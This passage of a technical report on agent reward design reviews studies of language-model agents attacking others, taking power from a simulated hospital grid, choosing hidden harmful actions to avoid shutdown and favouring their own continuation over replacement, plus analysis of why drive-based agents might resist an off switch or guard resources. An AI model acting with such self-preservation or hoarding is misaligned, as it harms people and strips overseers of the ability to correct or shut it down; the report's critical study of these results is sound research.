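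*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the problem with the positive version "survival bias". Suppose the expert finishes in five steps, and the agent earns 1 for each step that matches the expert's. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert to the end is worth about 4.9, while endlessly repeating a loop in which every second step matches is worth about 50. The negative version can make any quick ending look attractive, even one the expert would avoid.

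### Survival behaviour in language models

A language model agent can act without receiving any reward at the time. It reads a prompt that describes its situation and writes what it will do. If it protects itself, it may have learned to do so from the human text it was trained on.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents based on eight language models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by reaching a food source, and died if it ran out. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

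In one experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe path. Others had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt warned them that stepping on it would soon kill them. In another experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated this one after adding a sentence that told each agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents carried out the treasure task, attacked or shared:

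| Model | Task, safe path | Task, lethal path | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared | Shared ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
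| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83.3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The samples were small. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of runs, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. A fall from 100% to 33.3% would then be a fall from six runs to two, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Three models showed exactly this fall, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o's attacks is less certain, since no other model showed a drop that large. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the table and the text differ on which version of the prompt led to the attacks.

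An agent could avoid the poison without valuing its own life. The task was to collect the treasure, and an agent that cared only about that might also have refused to cross, because it would fail if it died on the way. The agents that obeyed on the lethal path moved only about 6 or 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, probably because the poison killed them. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure before it died.

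Reproduction fits an explanation based on human text better than one based on an agent's concern for its own energy. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, although this used 150 units of energy and gave them no food or protection. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up such habits because human writing is full of reasoning about survival, but they did not test this by varying the training text.

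### Survival at the expense of people

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested 11 language models in a setting where agents could survive by harming people. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt described using the grid as a serious ethical violation, but it also told each agent that its "primary goal is to survive", so agents that tried to preserve themselves were partly following instructions.

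In the hardest version, each agent started with 10 units and needed 12.5. The shared battery held another 10, so all four could survive by taking 2.5 each. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents used the hospital grid an average of 36 times per run, and o4-mini agents 34 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never used it, and only 45% of them survived.

Scarcity increased the agents' use of the grid but can't explain all of it. When every agent started with 30 units, far more than it needed, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents still used the grid about 25 times per run and o4-mini agents about 27 times. These agents seem to have been hoarding power as well as trying to survive.

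Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the worst-behaved models simulated feelings. Using the grid raised a "guilt" variable, which faded over the following turns. Giving or receiving power raised a "satisfaction" variable, as did visiting the table where agents could meet. When either variable was high, the program added a sentence to the agent's prompt, such as one stating that it felt strong guilt and had an impulse to put things right. These are the average numbers of times that agents used the grid in the hardest version:

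| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated feelings | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Both | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Both, with a record of past guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Feelings described in advance | 8.5 | 20.8 |

Guilt accounted for most of the effect, and nearly all of the agents still survived. However, the models only read sentences about guilt and satisfaction; they did not learn from these feelings as rewards or try to maximise them. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, describing the feelings in the original prompt worked about as well as describing them after each act. The timing mattered more for Qwen 2.5 72B. Some agents that knew about the guilt in advance planned to use the grid first and make amends later.

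The results also don't show that a simulated conscience can outweigh a need to survive, because the agents didn't need most of the power they took. With both feelings active, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents still took about 82 units per run from the grid, although the group started only 10 units short and had a shared battery that could cover the shortfall.

### Need or role-play

In both simulations, energy is only a number in the text that the model reads. When the number reaches zero, the program removes a character, but the language model keeps running. The experiments therefore show only that a language model writes decisions for a character that needs energy, and they can't show that the model itself needs it.

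Role-play could still matter in practice. If a language model steered the helper robot as though it were a frightened animal, the robot would refuse to go near the stairs. But role-play should change when the story changes, whereas a need should depend on what the agent stands to lose. When the simulation was called a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, even though the agents' energy and what happened when they ran out stayed the same. Masumori and Ikegami think this drop may mean that the earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It fits role-play at least as well, since a single sentence about the setting changed the behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady 50% is harder to explain as role-play, though three runs out of six is weak evidence.

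Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced. Studies from 2026 have tested newer models but used different designs, so they are not replications. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 1,000 situations in which an AI could avoid being shut down or replaced by doing something harmful. It asked each model for two decisions, one to show users and one to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public decisions and 92.7% of its hidden ones.

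Asking a model for a secret decision invites it to write a character with something to hide. Three small models tested by Lu and colleagues chose the harmful option in 14% to 46% of their hidden decisions, but in 4% to 8% of cases when asked for a single decision instead. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts.

Giving a model a reason to keep running also led to more harmful choices. Adding a reminder that its mission mattered most, and that it could no longer help anyone once shut down, more than doubled the harmful choices in all three small models. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. This looks more like the helper robot's reasoning about lost praise than like fear of death, although the reminder also gave the model a more dramatic role to play.

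Lu and colleagues then looked inside these models for a pattern of activity associated with self-preservation. Harmful choices became more common when they strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it, so the behaviour has an internal cause. But a model playing a character who wants to live would presumably also need to represent that wish internally, so finding the pattern doesn't show whether the wish belongs to the model or the character.

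Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured self-preservation indirectly. They gave 23 models the test scores of an old AI system and a slightly better replacement, then asked whether to make the switch. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the new one. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when answering as the old one, but replacing it when answering as the new one. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

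A model could score highly on this test by arguing for whichever role it was given, without caring whether it kept running. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also had models compare the two systems as an outsider. The outsider's verdicts generally matched those of the new system, so most of the bias came from models in the old system's role. This makes it less likely that the models were simply arguing for their assigned role, but the old system was still only a role, and the answers had no effect on whether the model itself stayed in use. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not motives.

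The answers also changed with the description of the replacement. When the prompt called it a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same model with some further training, the rate for one reasoning model fell from 33.2% to 16.7%. An agent that resists replacement in order to pursue its goals has less reason to resist if its successor will pursue them too. But a character might also accept a successor that it regards as itself. The same model's rate fell to 19.7% when the prompt mentioned that this was an evaluation, so it may sometimes have tailored its answers to suit the testers.

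The most direct evidence that training text can produce self-preservation comes from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). Researchers trained a model on answers in which an AI explained why its own continued operation mattered. For comparison, they used answers that recommended keeping the AI running for practical reasons, without any personal stake. They tested the models in 36 conversations of up to eight turns. The answers with a personal stake produced the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation, a user asked a university help-desk assistant for a short incident note, and the model used it to argue for staying available during a change of systems. It did not refuse the request or lie. The experiment does not measure how much ordinary human writing contributes to self-preservation.

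The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation in pursuit of a goal from simpler patterns that the test scenarios trigger. In one study it assesses, Lynch and colleagues threatened 16 models with shutdown and made a harmful act the only way to protect their goals. Some models justified the act by citing their value to the organisation rather than any interest of their own. The review also notes that the studies it covers tested only reactions to an immediate threat. An agent that expects to lose future rewards has reason to act much earlier, for example by gathering resources or hiding its abilities before anyone considers switching it off.

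## Internal needs as set points to be maintained

A robot that receives a reward of 0.2 for every step it stays powered on gets the same reward whether its battery is full or nearly empty. But charging matters a great deal at 5% and hardly at all at 95%, and overcharging can damage the battery. Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds this difference into the reward. It is named after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

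### From a need to a reward

The standard version comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who wanted to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Each internal need is a number h, such as the amount of stored energy, with a set point h* that the agent tries to maintain. The drive D measures how far all the needs are from their set points:

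D = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

To compute it, take each need's distance from its set point, whether above or below, and raise it to the power n. Then add the results and take the m-th root. The drive is 0 only when every need is at its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the helper robot needs both energy and company. Like the battery's charge, company is a level, which rises when the robot spends time with people and falls when it is alone. Let n be 4 and m be 2, and suppose the robot is 4 units short of energy and 2 units short of company. The drive is √(4⁴ + 2⁴) = √272, or about 16.49. One unit of charge would lower the drive to √(3⁴ + 2⁴), or about 9.85, for a reward of 6.64. One unit of company would lower it only to √(4⁴ + 1⁴), or about 16.03, for a reward of 0.46.

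| Energy deficit | Company deficit | Drive | One unit of charge earns | One unit of company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16.49 | 6.64 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.85 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.66 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.49 | 0.46 | 6.64 |

The robot in the first row charges twice and then has no preference between charging and company. In the last row the two deficits are swapped, and the robot prefers company. A unit of charge is worth about 14 units of company in the first row and about a fourteenth of one in the last, so the exchange rate between energy and company depends on the robot's state. The reward is still a single number, and it is Markovian as long as the state includes both levels.

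The exponents produce this effect. If n and m were both 1, the drive would be the plain sum of the deficits. One unit of either need would then always earn 1, however low the battery was. Keramati and Gutkin show that when n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, the drive reproduces four patterns in animal behaviour. (A recent review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), swaps the two letters, so its condition reads m > n > 1.)

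Three of the patterns are that larger portions are more rewarding, that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and that one need can suppress interest in another, as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In the example, when the robot is 4 units short of energy, a unit of charge gives a reward of 7 if the robot has all the company it needs, but only 4.27 if it is also 4 units short of company.

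The remaining pattern is risk aversion. Suppose the robot is short only of energy, again by 4 units. A guaranteed two units of charge would earn a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. A coin flip between four units and none would earn 16 or 0, an average of 8, so the robot prefers the guaranteed charge. Eight units would earn nothing, because the robot would end up as far above the set point as it started below it.

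An agent can learn from this reward with an ordinary method such as Q-learning, and can therefore learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up at the cue kept its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours. A helper robot could similarly learn to charge its battery before a long visit.

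### What maximising this reward achieves

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set points. Call the starting drive D₀ and the later ones D₁, D₂ and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

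D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it maximizes its return by minimizing the sum in the second bracket, which is the total discounted drive.

The proof requires the discount factor γ to be less than 1. Suppose one robot goes straight to its charger, and its drive falls from 16 to 4 to 0. Another wanders off first, and its drive goes from 16 to 25 to 4 to 0. Without discounting, both receive a total reward of 16, because only the starting and final drives count. At γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 15.6 and the detour 13.14. An agent that did not discount would have no reason to avoid the detour, even if a drive of 25 put it in danger.

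The proof also assumes that every path ends at the set point, where the drive is 0. An agent that runs indefinitely has no such endpoint, but the result still holds if its drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) extend the result to continuous time in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. They object that in the original theory the agent's internal state stays fixed when it does nothing, so it could reach its set point once and then stop acting. In their model, the body continually uses up resources that the agent has to replace.

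*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies a more general problem, in which an agent's objective depends on the whole distribution of possible returns and the agent keeps a running total of what it has collected so far. When the goal is to reduce drive, the paper's method for turning this problem into ordinary reinforcement learning gives exactly Keramati and Gutkin's reward.

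None of the paths in the original proof ends in death. If a robot can shut down, and shutdown is worth 0 as in the earlier examples, the formula gives it a reason to resist the off switch when its charge is low but not when all its needs are at their set points. In the second case it starts with D₀ = 0, so any later drift makes its return negative. For instance, if its drive alternates between 0 and 1, its rewards alternate between −1 and 1, and its return at γ = 0.9 is about −0.53, slightly worse than shutting down. A robot with a drive of 16 and a charger nearby, however, can gain almost 16 by staying on. A designer who wants the robot to protect itself at full charge as well would have to add a penalty for shutdown.

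An agent can't learn from its own death, so it has to learn to avoid dangerous levels without reaching them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point, did not know the value of any action, and moved one unit up or down at each step. One agent never went more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the furthest went 61 units away. An agent that moves at random seldom takes many steps in the same direction, and each time it turns back, it has learned that moving further away reduces its reward. But if 50 units had been fatal, some of these agents could have died. Gradual learning also wouldn't help with a staircase, where one step can do all the damage.

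The agent may also misjudge how much an outcome will help. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the effect of food from its taste and smell, which would explain why they seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. Similarly, a robot that used the sound of voices to judge whether it had company might try to meet its social need with a radio. The equivalence between reward and stability holds only if such estimates are right on average.

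### Company as a need or as a reward to maximise

The set point for company in the example goes beyond the original theory. Keramati and Gutkin apply the theory only to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and leave social rewards for future work. A designer therefore has to decide whether praise should fill a need or count as a separate reward. The two designs behave very differently when praise is plentiful, because the need can be filled, while the robot can always use more of the separate reward.

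If a robot's energy drive is the square of its energy deficit, as it is with n = 4 and m = 2 when energy is the only need, one unit of charge earns a reward of 7 at a deficit of 4, 5 at a deficit of 3 and 3 at a deficit of 2. Suppose the robot can instead receive praise, a separate reward of 3 per step, and compares only the rewards for its next step. It will then choose charging over praise once its deficit exceeds 2. If more enthusiastic praise raises that reward to 9, the robot will let its battery run lower, charging only once its deficit exceeds 5.

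Now suppose praise raises the robot's level of company, which has a set point. A crowd of admirers soon fills that need. At an energy deficit of 4, one more unit of company would take the robot past its set point and give a reward of −0.03, while a unit of charge would give 7. The robot goes to charge, however enthusiastic the crowd is. After a week in an empty house, this robot would seek company more eagerly because its company deficit would have grown, whereas the other robot would value praise exactly as much as before.

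It may seem odd for a robot to lose reward when it has too much company. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* covers a variant that counts deviations in only one direction. If only a shortage of company counted, extra company would give the robot a reward of 0 rather than a negative one, and the robot would be indifferent to it.

Praise could also do both jobs at once. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of hunger:

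r = D(before) − D(after) + T

If the drive is the square of a single deficit and each portion adds K units, a bonus of T per portion has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With one unit per portion and a bonus of 6, the animal settles 3 units above its set point. A robot that needed company but also enjoyed praise for its own sake would overshoot in the same way, but it would eventually stop, unlike a robot that only maximised praise.

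A set point that moves could remove even this limit. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that set points that adapt to experience could explain drug tolerance and addiction. If the robot's set point for company rose to match the amount it had recently received, no amount of praise would satisfy it for long.

A need for company doesn't make the robot helpful, either. The level measures the robot's own contact with people, so once it reaches its set point, the robot has no reason to fetch a glass of water for someone who is thirsty. It would have one if the designer added that person's drive to the robot's own.

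### The case for bounded goals

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that goals with a set point are safer than goals an agent can pursue without limit. Too much food harms the need it was supposed to meet, so an agent that understands the goal has a reason to stop. The limit also gives the agent less to gain from extreme actions. And because food can't make up for a lack of water, an agent with several needs can't do well by pursuing only one.

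Drives are never negative, so the formula for the return limits the stakes: the return can't exceed D₀. A robot with a drive of 16.49 can gain at most 16.49, whether it uses the charger in the hall or takes over the neighbourhood's power supply. A robot rewarded for each word of praise has no such limit if it can find ways to attract more people.

Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks to test whether agents can learn bounded goals. Joel Pyykkö co-authored the early versions. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid. In the simplest homeostasis benchmark, it loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high. Other benchmarks add gold and silver to collect, a need for water, predators to avoid, food that regrows slowly, or a second agent that needs the same food.

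Pihlakas tested three reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three designs of neural network, after about a million steps of training. GPT-4o mini, a language model, had one practice episode and one test. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed handwritten rules. These are average scores on maps that changed between episodes:

| Benchmark | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
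|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and water, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The best trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly but did no better than chance at keeping their food level within limits. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible. On a map that never changed, the best trained agent improved to −72.91, which is still a poor score.

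Pihlakas designed the benchmark to detect greedy agents, but these totals may reflect starvation instead. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. An agent that never ate or drank would produce this pattern, because it would lose the same amount on each need. Several trained agents averaged exactly the same two scores on the unchanging map. Adding gold and silver raised GPT-4o mini's score by about 18 points, as it would for an agent that collected treasure and ignored both needs. The totals combine the penalties for too little and too much, so they can't be used to tell starvation from greed.

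A follow-up, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), gives clearer evidence of excess. It removed the map and gave language models only numbers. At each step, the model chose how much to add to a level with a set point of 100, and the level also drifted at random. The model earned 1 point per unit it consumed and lost 10 points for every unit of deviation once the level was more than 10 units from the set point. It could see its whole history of actions and rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played ten episodes of 100 steps.

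Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to maintain, but with two independent levels, both often started well and then drove one of them far above its set point. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added to the second level by 5 units at almost every step. By the end, that level was 10,978 units too high, while the first was only 3 units off. The last large addition, 325 units, earned 325 points when the penalty for excess was already over 100,000 points per step. The small reward for consuming can't explain this behavior, and the model could have stopped adding to the excess by entering zero.

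Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers or assume by default that more is better. The steady jumps of 5 fit the first explanation well. So does another run, in which GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 units of a renewable resource in an endless cycle, even though the supply had reached its maximum and the model could have taken more. But neither model was being trained on these rewards by reinforcement learning; each only read them as text. The experiment therefore shows that describing a bounded goal to a language model may not be enough to make it behave accordingly, but leaves open whether an agent trained on a drive would show the same runaway behavior.

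It is also unclear how often the models failed. In a separate summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that they looked at individual runs because the failures begin at different steps and affect different needs, so averages hide them. They had good reason to publish the logs, but a count of failed runs would also have helped. Both models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

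### Choosing and learning the set points

Someone has to choose a robot's set points, whereas animals got theirs from evolution. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that monitor their own condition, requires choosing a preferred range and an importance weight for each internal variable, plus a number, λ, that sets the influence of all of them relative to the agent's task. The proposal suggests that this could stop success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. However, if the agent simply adds a term for the internal variables to its task reward, this will work only when λ is large enough for severe instability to outweigh the largest task reward the agent will ever meet.

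Even the choice of units can reverse a decision. In the last row of the earlier table, the robot was 2 units short of energy and 4 short of company, and it preferred company by 6.64 to 0.46. Suppose the designer measures energy in units half the size, so that the same shortage counts as 4. The same amount of charge now earns a reward of 6.13 and a unit of company earns 4.27, so the robot prefers to charge, even though its battery is in the same state as before. A manufacturer that wanted people to spend more time with the robot could get the opposite result by raising the set point for company.

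More needs also make learning slower. If each need has ten possible levels, two needs have 100 combinations and six have a million, and the right action may differ in each. Laurençon and colleagues note that a model with more internal variables is more realistic but less efficient to simulate. Yoshida and colleagues point out that several needs complicate exploration, since an animal that has just found water has to stay near it and also look for food. One proposed remedy is to give each need its own learner.

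The needs may also affect one another. A fever raises the body above its normal temperature but helps it fight an infection. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a homeostatic agent could learn to accept such a short-term deviation because the agent minimises total deviation over time. A simple controller that corrected each need separately would try to bring the fever down.

An agent whose needs are fully satisfied may also have no reason to learn anything new. The researcher Harry Klopf made this objection in 1982. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), he thought theories based on minimising deviations were too limited to explain intelligence, and that an agent needed something open-ended to maximise. Yoshida and colleagues propose combining a drive with curiosity, which could encourage the robot to explore. But curiosity has no obvious set point, so adding it brings back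 a reward that the agent can pursue without limit.

### Securing a bounded goal

An agent can want a limited amount of something and still have no limit on what it will do to keep it. For example, an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a box would have no use for more once they are there, but it could still count them again, guard the box or build a fortress around it. Each precaution might raise the chance that the paperclips stay there from 99.99% to 99.999%. If precautions have no downside for the AI, it has reason to take any that raises that chance, however slightly.

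The drive formula can strengthen this incentive. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone will unplug the robot's charger and leave it with an energy deficit of 10. With a squared drive, that deficit counts as 100, so the risk adds an average of 1 to the daily drive, as much as being 1 unit short of energy every day. The robot would therefore accept a permanent shortage of almost 1 unit to remove the risk, for example by using energy to guard the socket. The same risk aversion makes it choose a certain charge over a gamble.

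A designer could attach a small penalty to every action, so that small improvements were no longer worth the effort. But a capable agent might avoid the penalty by writing a second program that did the guarding and had no such penalty. Having several needs offers some protection, because a robot that guarded its socket all day would run short of company, and a helper program with the same needs would have the same reason to stop. This works only if the precaution interferes with another need, so it would do little to restrain a robot that could lock the charger in a cupboard and then go and find company.

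## The case for adding everything into one reward

The drive combines several needs into one number with a formula from the study of animals. Designers more often use a weighted sum, the standard answer to conflicting rewards, so that the helper robot maximises one return that covers both praise and its battery. A weighted sum is convenient, and there is also a mathematical case for it.

### One number for any goal

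The broadest defence is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). If this is right, some single reward must capture a robot's goals of being helpful and staying charged, however hard that reward is to find.

Sutton and three colleagues later made a different claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021). They argue that an agent maximising one reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, language, social skills and other abilities associated with intelligence. They hold that one number can represent many goals, because it can capture weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and prefer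 to solve the general problem because they think its solution would cover the special cases, whose own solutions usually don't generalise.

They also argue that an agent with a single reward learns to combine its abilities. If a designer gives each ability its own goal, something else has to combine them. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance attack and defence because balanced play won games, without being told how much each was worth.

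The Go example works well because winning determines how much attack and defence matter. The helper robot's owner has nothing comparable for deciding how much praise and battery safety matter.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what conditions preferences must meet for a single reward to express them. The preferences are over histories, meaning complete sequences of what happens and what the agent does, and over gambles between histories. They can belong to the agent or its designer, and here we assume they belong to the robot's designer.

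Completeness requires that, for any two histories, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. She must be able to compare a day of praise that ends with a flat battery with a day alone at the charger. If she finds them equally good, a little extra praise should make her prefer the first day, but if she can't compare them, it may not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

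Transitivity rules out cycles in her preferences. If she prefers helping all day to alternating, and alternating to charging all day, she must prefer helping to charging. If she preferred charging to helping, no set of scores could match her preferences, because helping would need a higher score than alternating, alternating a higher score than charging, and charging a higher score than helping.

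Independence means that adding the same risk to two options should not change which one she prefers. Suppose she prefers a day of praise to a day at the charger, then learns that a coin flip will decide whether a power cut ruins the day. She should still prefer the day of praise, because the power cut is equally likely whichever she chooses.

A sensible safety rule can violate independence, even though independence sounds hard to reject. Suppose she wants as much praise as possible, provided the chance of a flat battery is at most 5%. She turns down a plan that earns 10 in praise with an 8% risk, and picks a safe plan that earns 4. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether she follows her chosen plan or spends the day at the charger, which earns no praise and carries no risk. The risky plan's overall risk falls to an acceptable 4%, and its average praise is 5 against the safe plan's 2, so she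 now prefers the risky plan. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can violate independence in this way, and can also violate continuity.

Suppose her best outcome is a day with plenty of praise and a full battery, her worst is a ruined battery, and a quiet day at the charger falls in between. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good to her as the quiet day. If she breaks even at a 1% chance of ruin, the quiet day is worth 0.99 on a scale from 0 for ruin to 1 for the best day. The same method gives a number for every other outcome. If she would refuse every gamble that could ruin the battery, however small the chance, she has no break-even point, so her preferences violate continuity.

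These four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Together they guarantee that the designer has a utility, which assigns a number to each history so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. She could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility. But that amount might depend on everything that happened before, so the robot would need a perfect memory.

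A condition on time, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes this problem. If the same step t comes before two possible futures A and B, the difference in utility between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

For example, suppose an evening of praise is worth 10 units more than an evening of charging, and γ is 0.9 for an afternoon of cleaning. Then cleaning followed by praise must be worth 9 units more than cleaning followed by charging.

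A designer who wanted the robot to help for half the day and charge for the other half, in either order, would violate this condition. For the afternoon, she would prefer whichever activity the robot had not done that morning, so her preference would reverse depending on the morning's activity. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot turn a positive difference into a negative one. She could fix this by recording the morning's activity in the state, so that charging after a morning of helping counted as a different event from charging after a morning of charging.

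Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a Markovian reward r and a discount factor γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. This is the return described at the start of this report, except that the discount factor may vary between steps. The reward is unique apart from its scale, and an efficient algorithm can compute it from the preferences.

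The theorem leaves the reward hypothesis open because it doesn't establish whether a reasonable goal can violate one of its conditions. Psychologists have found many situations in which people's choices violate these conditions, but Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour can differ from the goals behind it.

The theorem also doesn't determine how to build the reward. A designer could use a weighted sum of praise and battery safety, or she could build a single reward that isn't a weighted sum, for example by counting praise only when the battery is above 20%.

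### Harsanyi's argument for weights

The argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who asked in 1955 how to combine the interests of different people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to an agent with several objectives. Suppose the helper robot's gambles are ranked once by praise alone, once by battery alone, and once overall, and that each ranking satisfies the first four conditions. Suppose also that whenever two gambles are equally good for praise and equally good for the battery, they are equally good overall, a condition called Pareto indifference. The overall value must then be a weighted sum of the two separate values, plus a constant.

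Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for the robot. Write each outcome as a pair, with praise first and battery safety second, and compare two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Apart | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |

Suppose one coin flip gives an agent either (10, 10) or (0, 0), and another gives it either (10, 0) or (0, 10), where the first number is praise and the second is battery safety. In both flips, praise has an even chance of being 10 or 0, and so does battery safety. By Pareto indifference, the two flips are therefore equally good overall. If (0, 0) is worth nothing, the value of (10, 10) must equal the sum of the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10), with no bonus for having both or penalty for having neither.

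Intermediate scores can be valued by comparing them with gambles. If 4 points of praise are as good as a 40% chance of 10 points, then (4, 0) is worth 40% as much as (10, 0). The overall values of (10, 0) and (0, 10) therefore determine the weights.

The obvious objection is that the two coin flips are not equally good. A designer might prefer "apart" because it guarantees that something goes right. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles.

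The drive violates it in the opposite direction. With the exponents used earlier, a coin flip between being 4 units short of both energy and company and being short of neither gives an average drive of about 11.3. A coin flip between being 4 units short of only energy and 4 units short of only company gives an average of 16. The robot therefore prefers the first gamble, in which the shortages occur together. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is a single number, but no weighted sum of separate scores for energy and company could reproduce it.

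Pitis emphasises that Harsanyi's weights are the same in every state. A unit of charge can still be worth more when the battery is low, because the battery's own score can rise more steeply at low charge. But it can't become worth less because the robot is lonely, as it does with the drive. Pitis also proves that Markovian rewards can generally be added into another Markovian reward only if they share a discount factor. With different discount factors, a robot that cared about praise mostly today but about its battery for years could plan to start looking after the battery tomorrow, then make the same plan again the next day.

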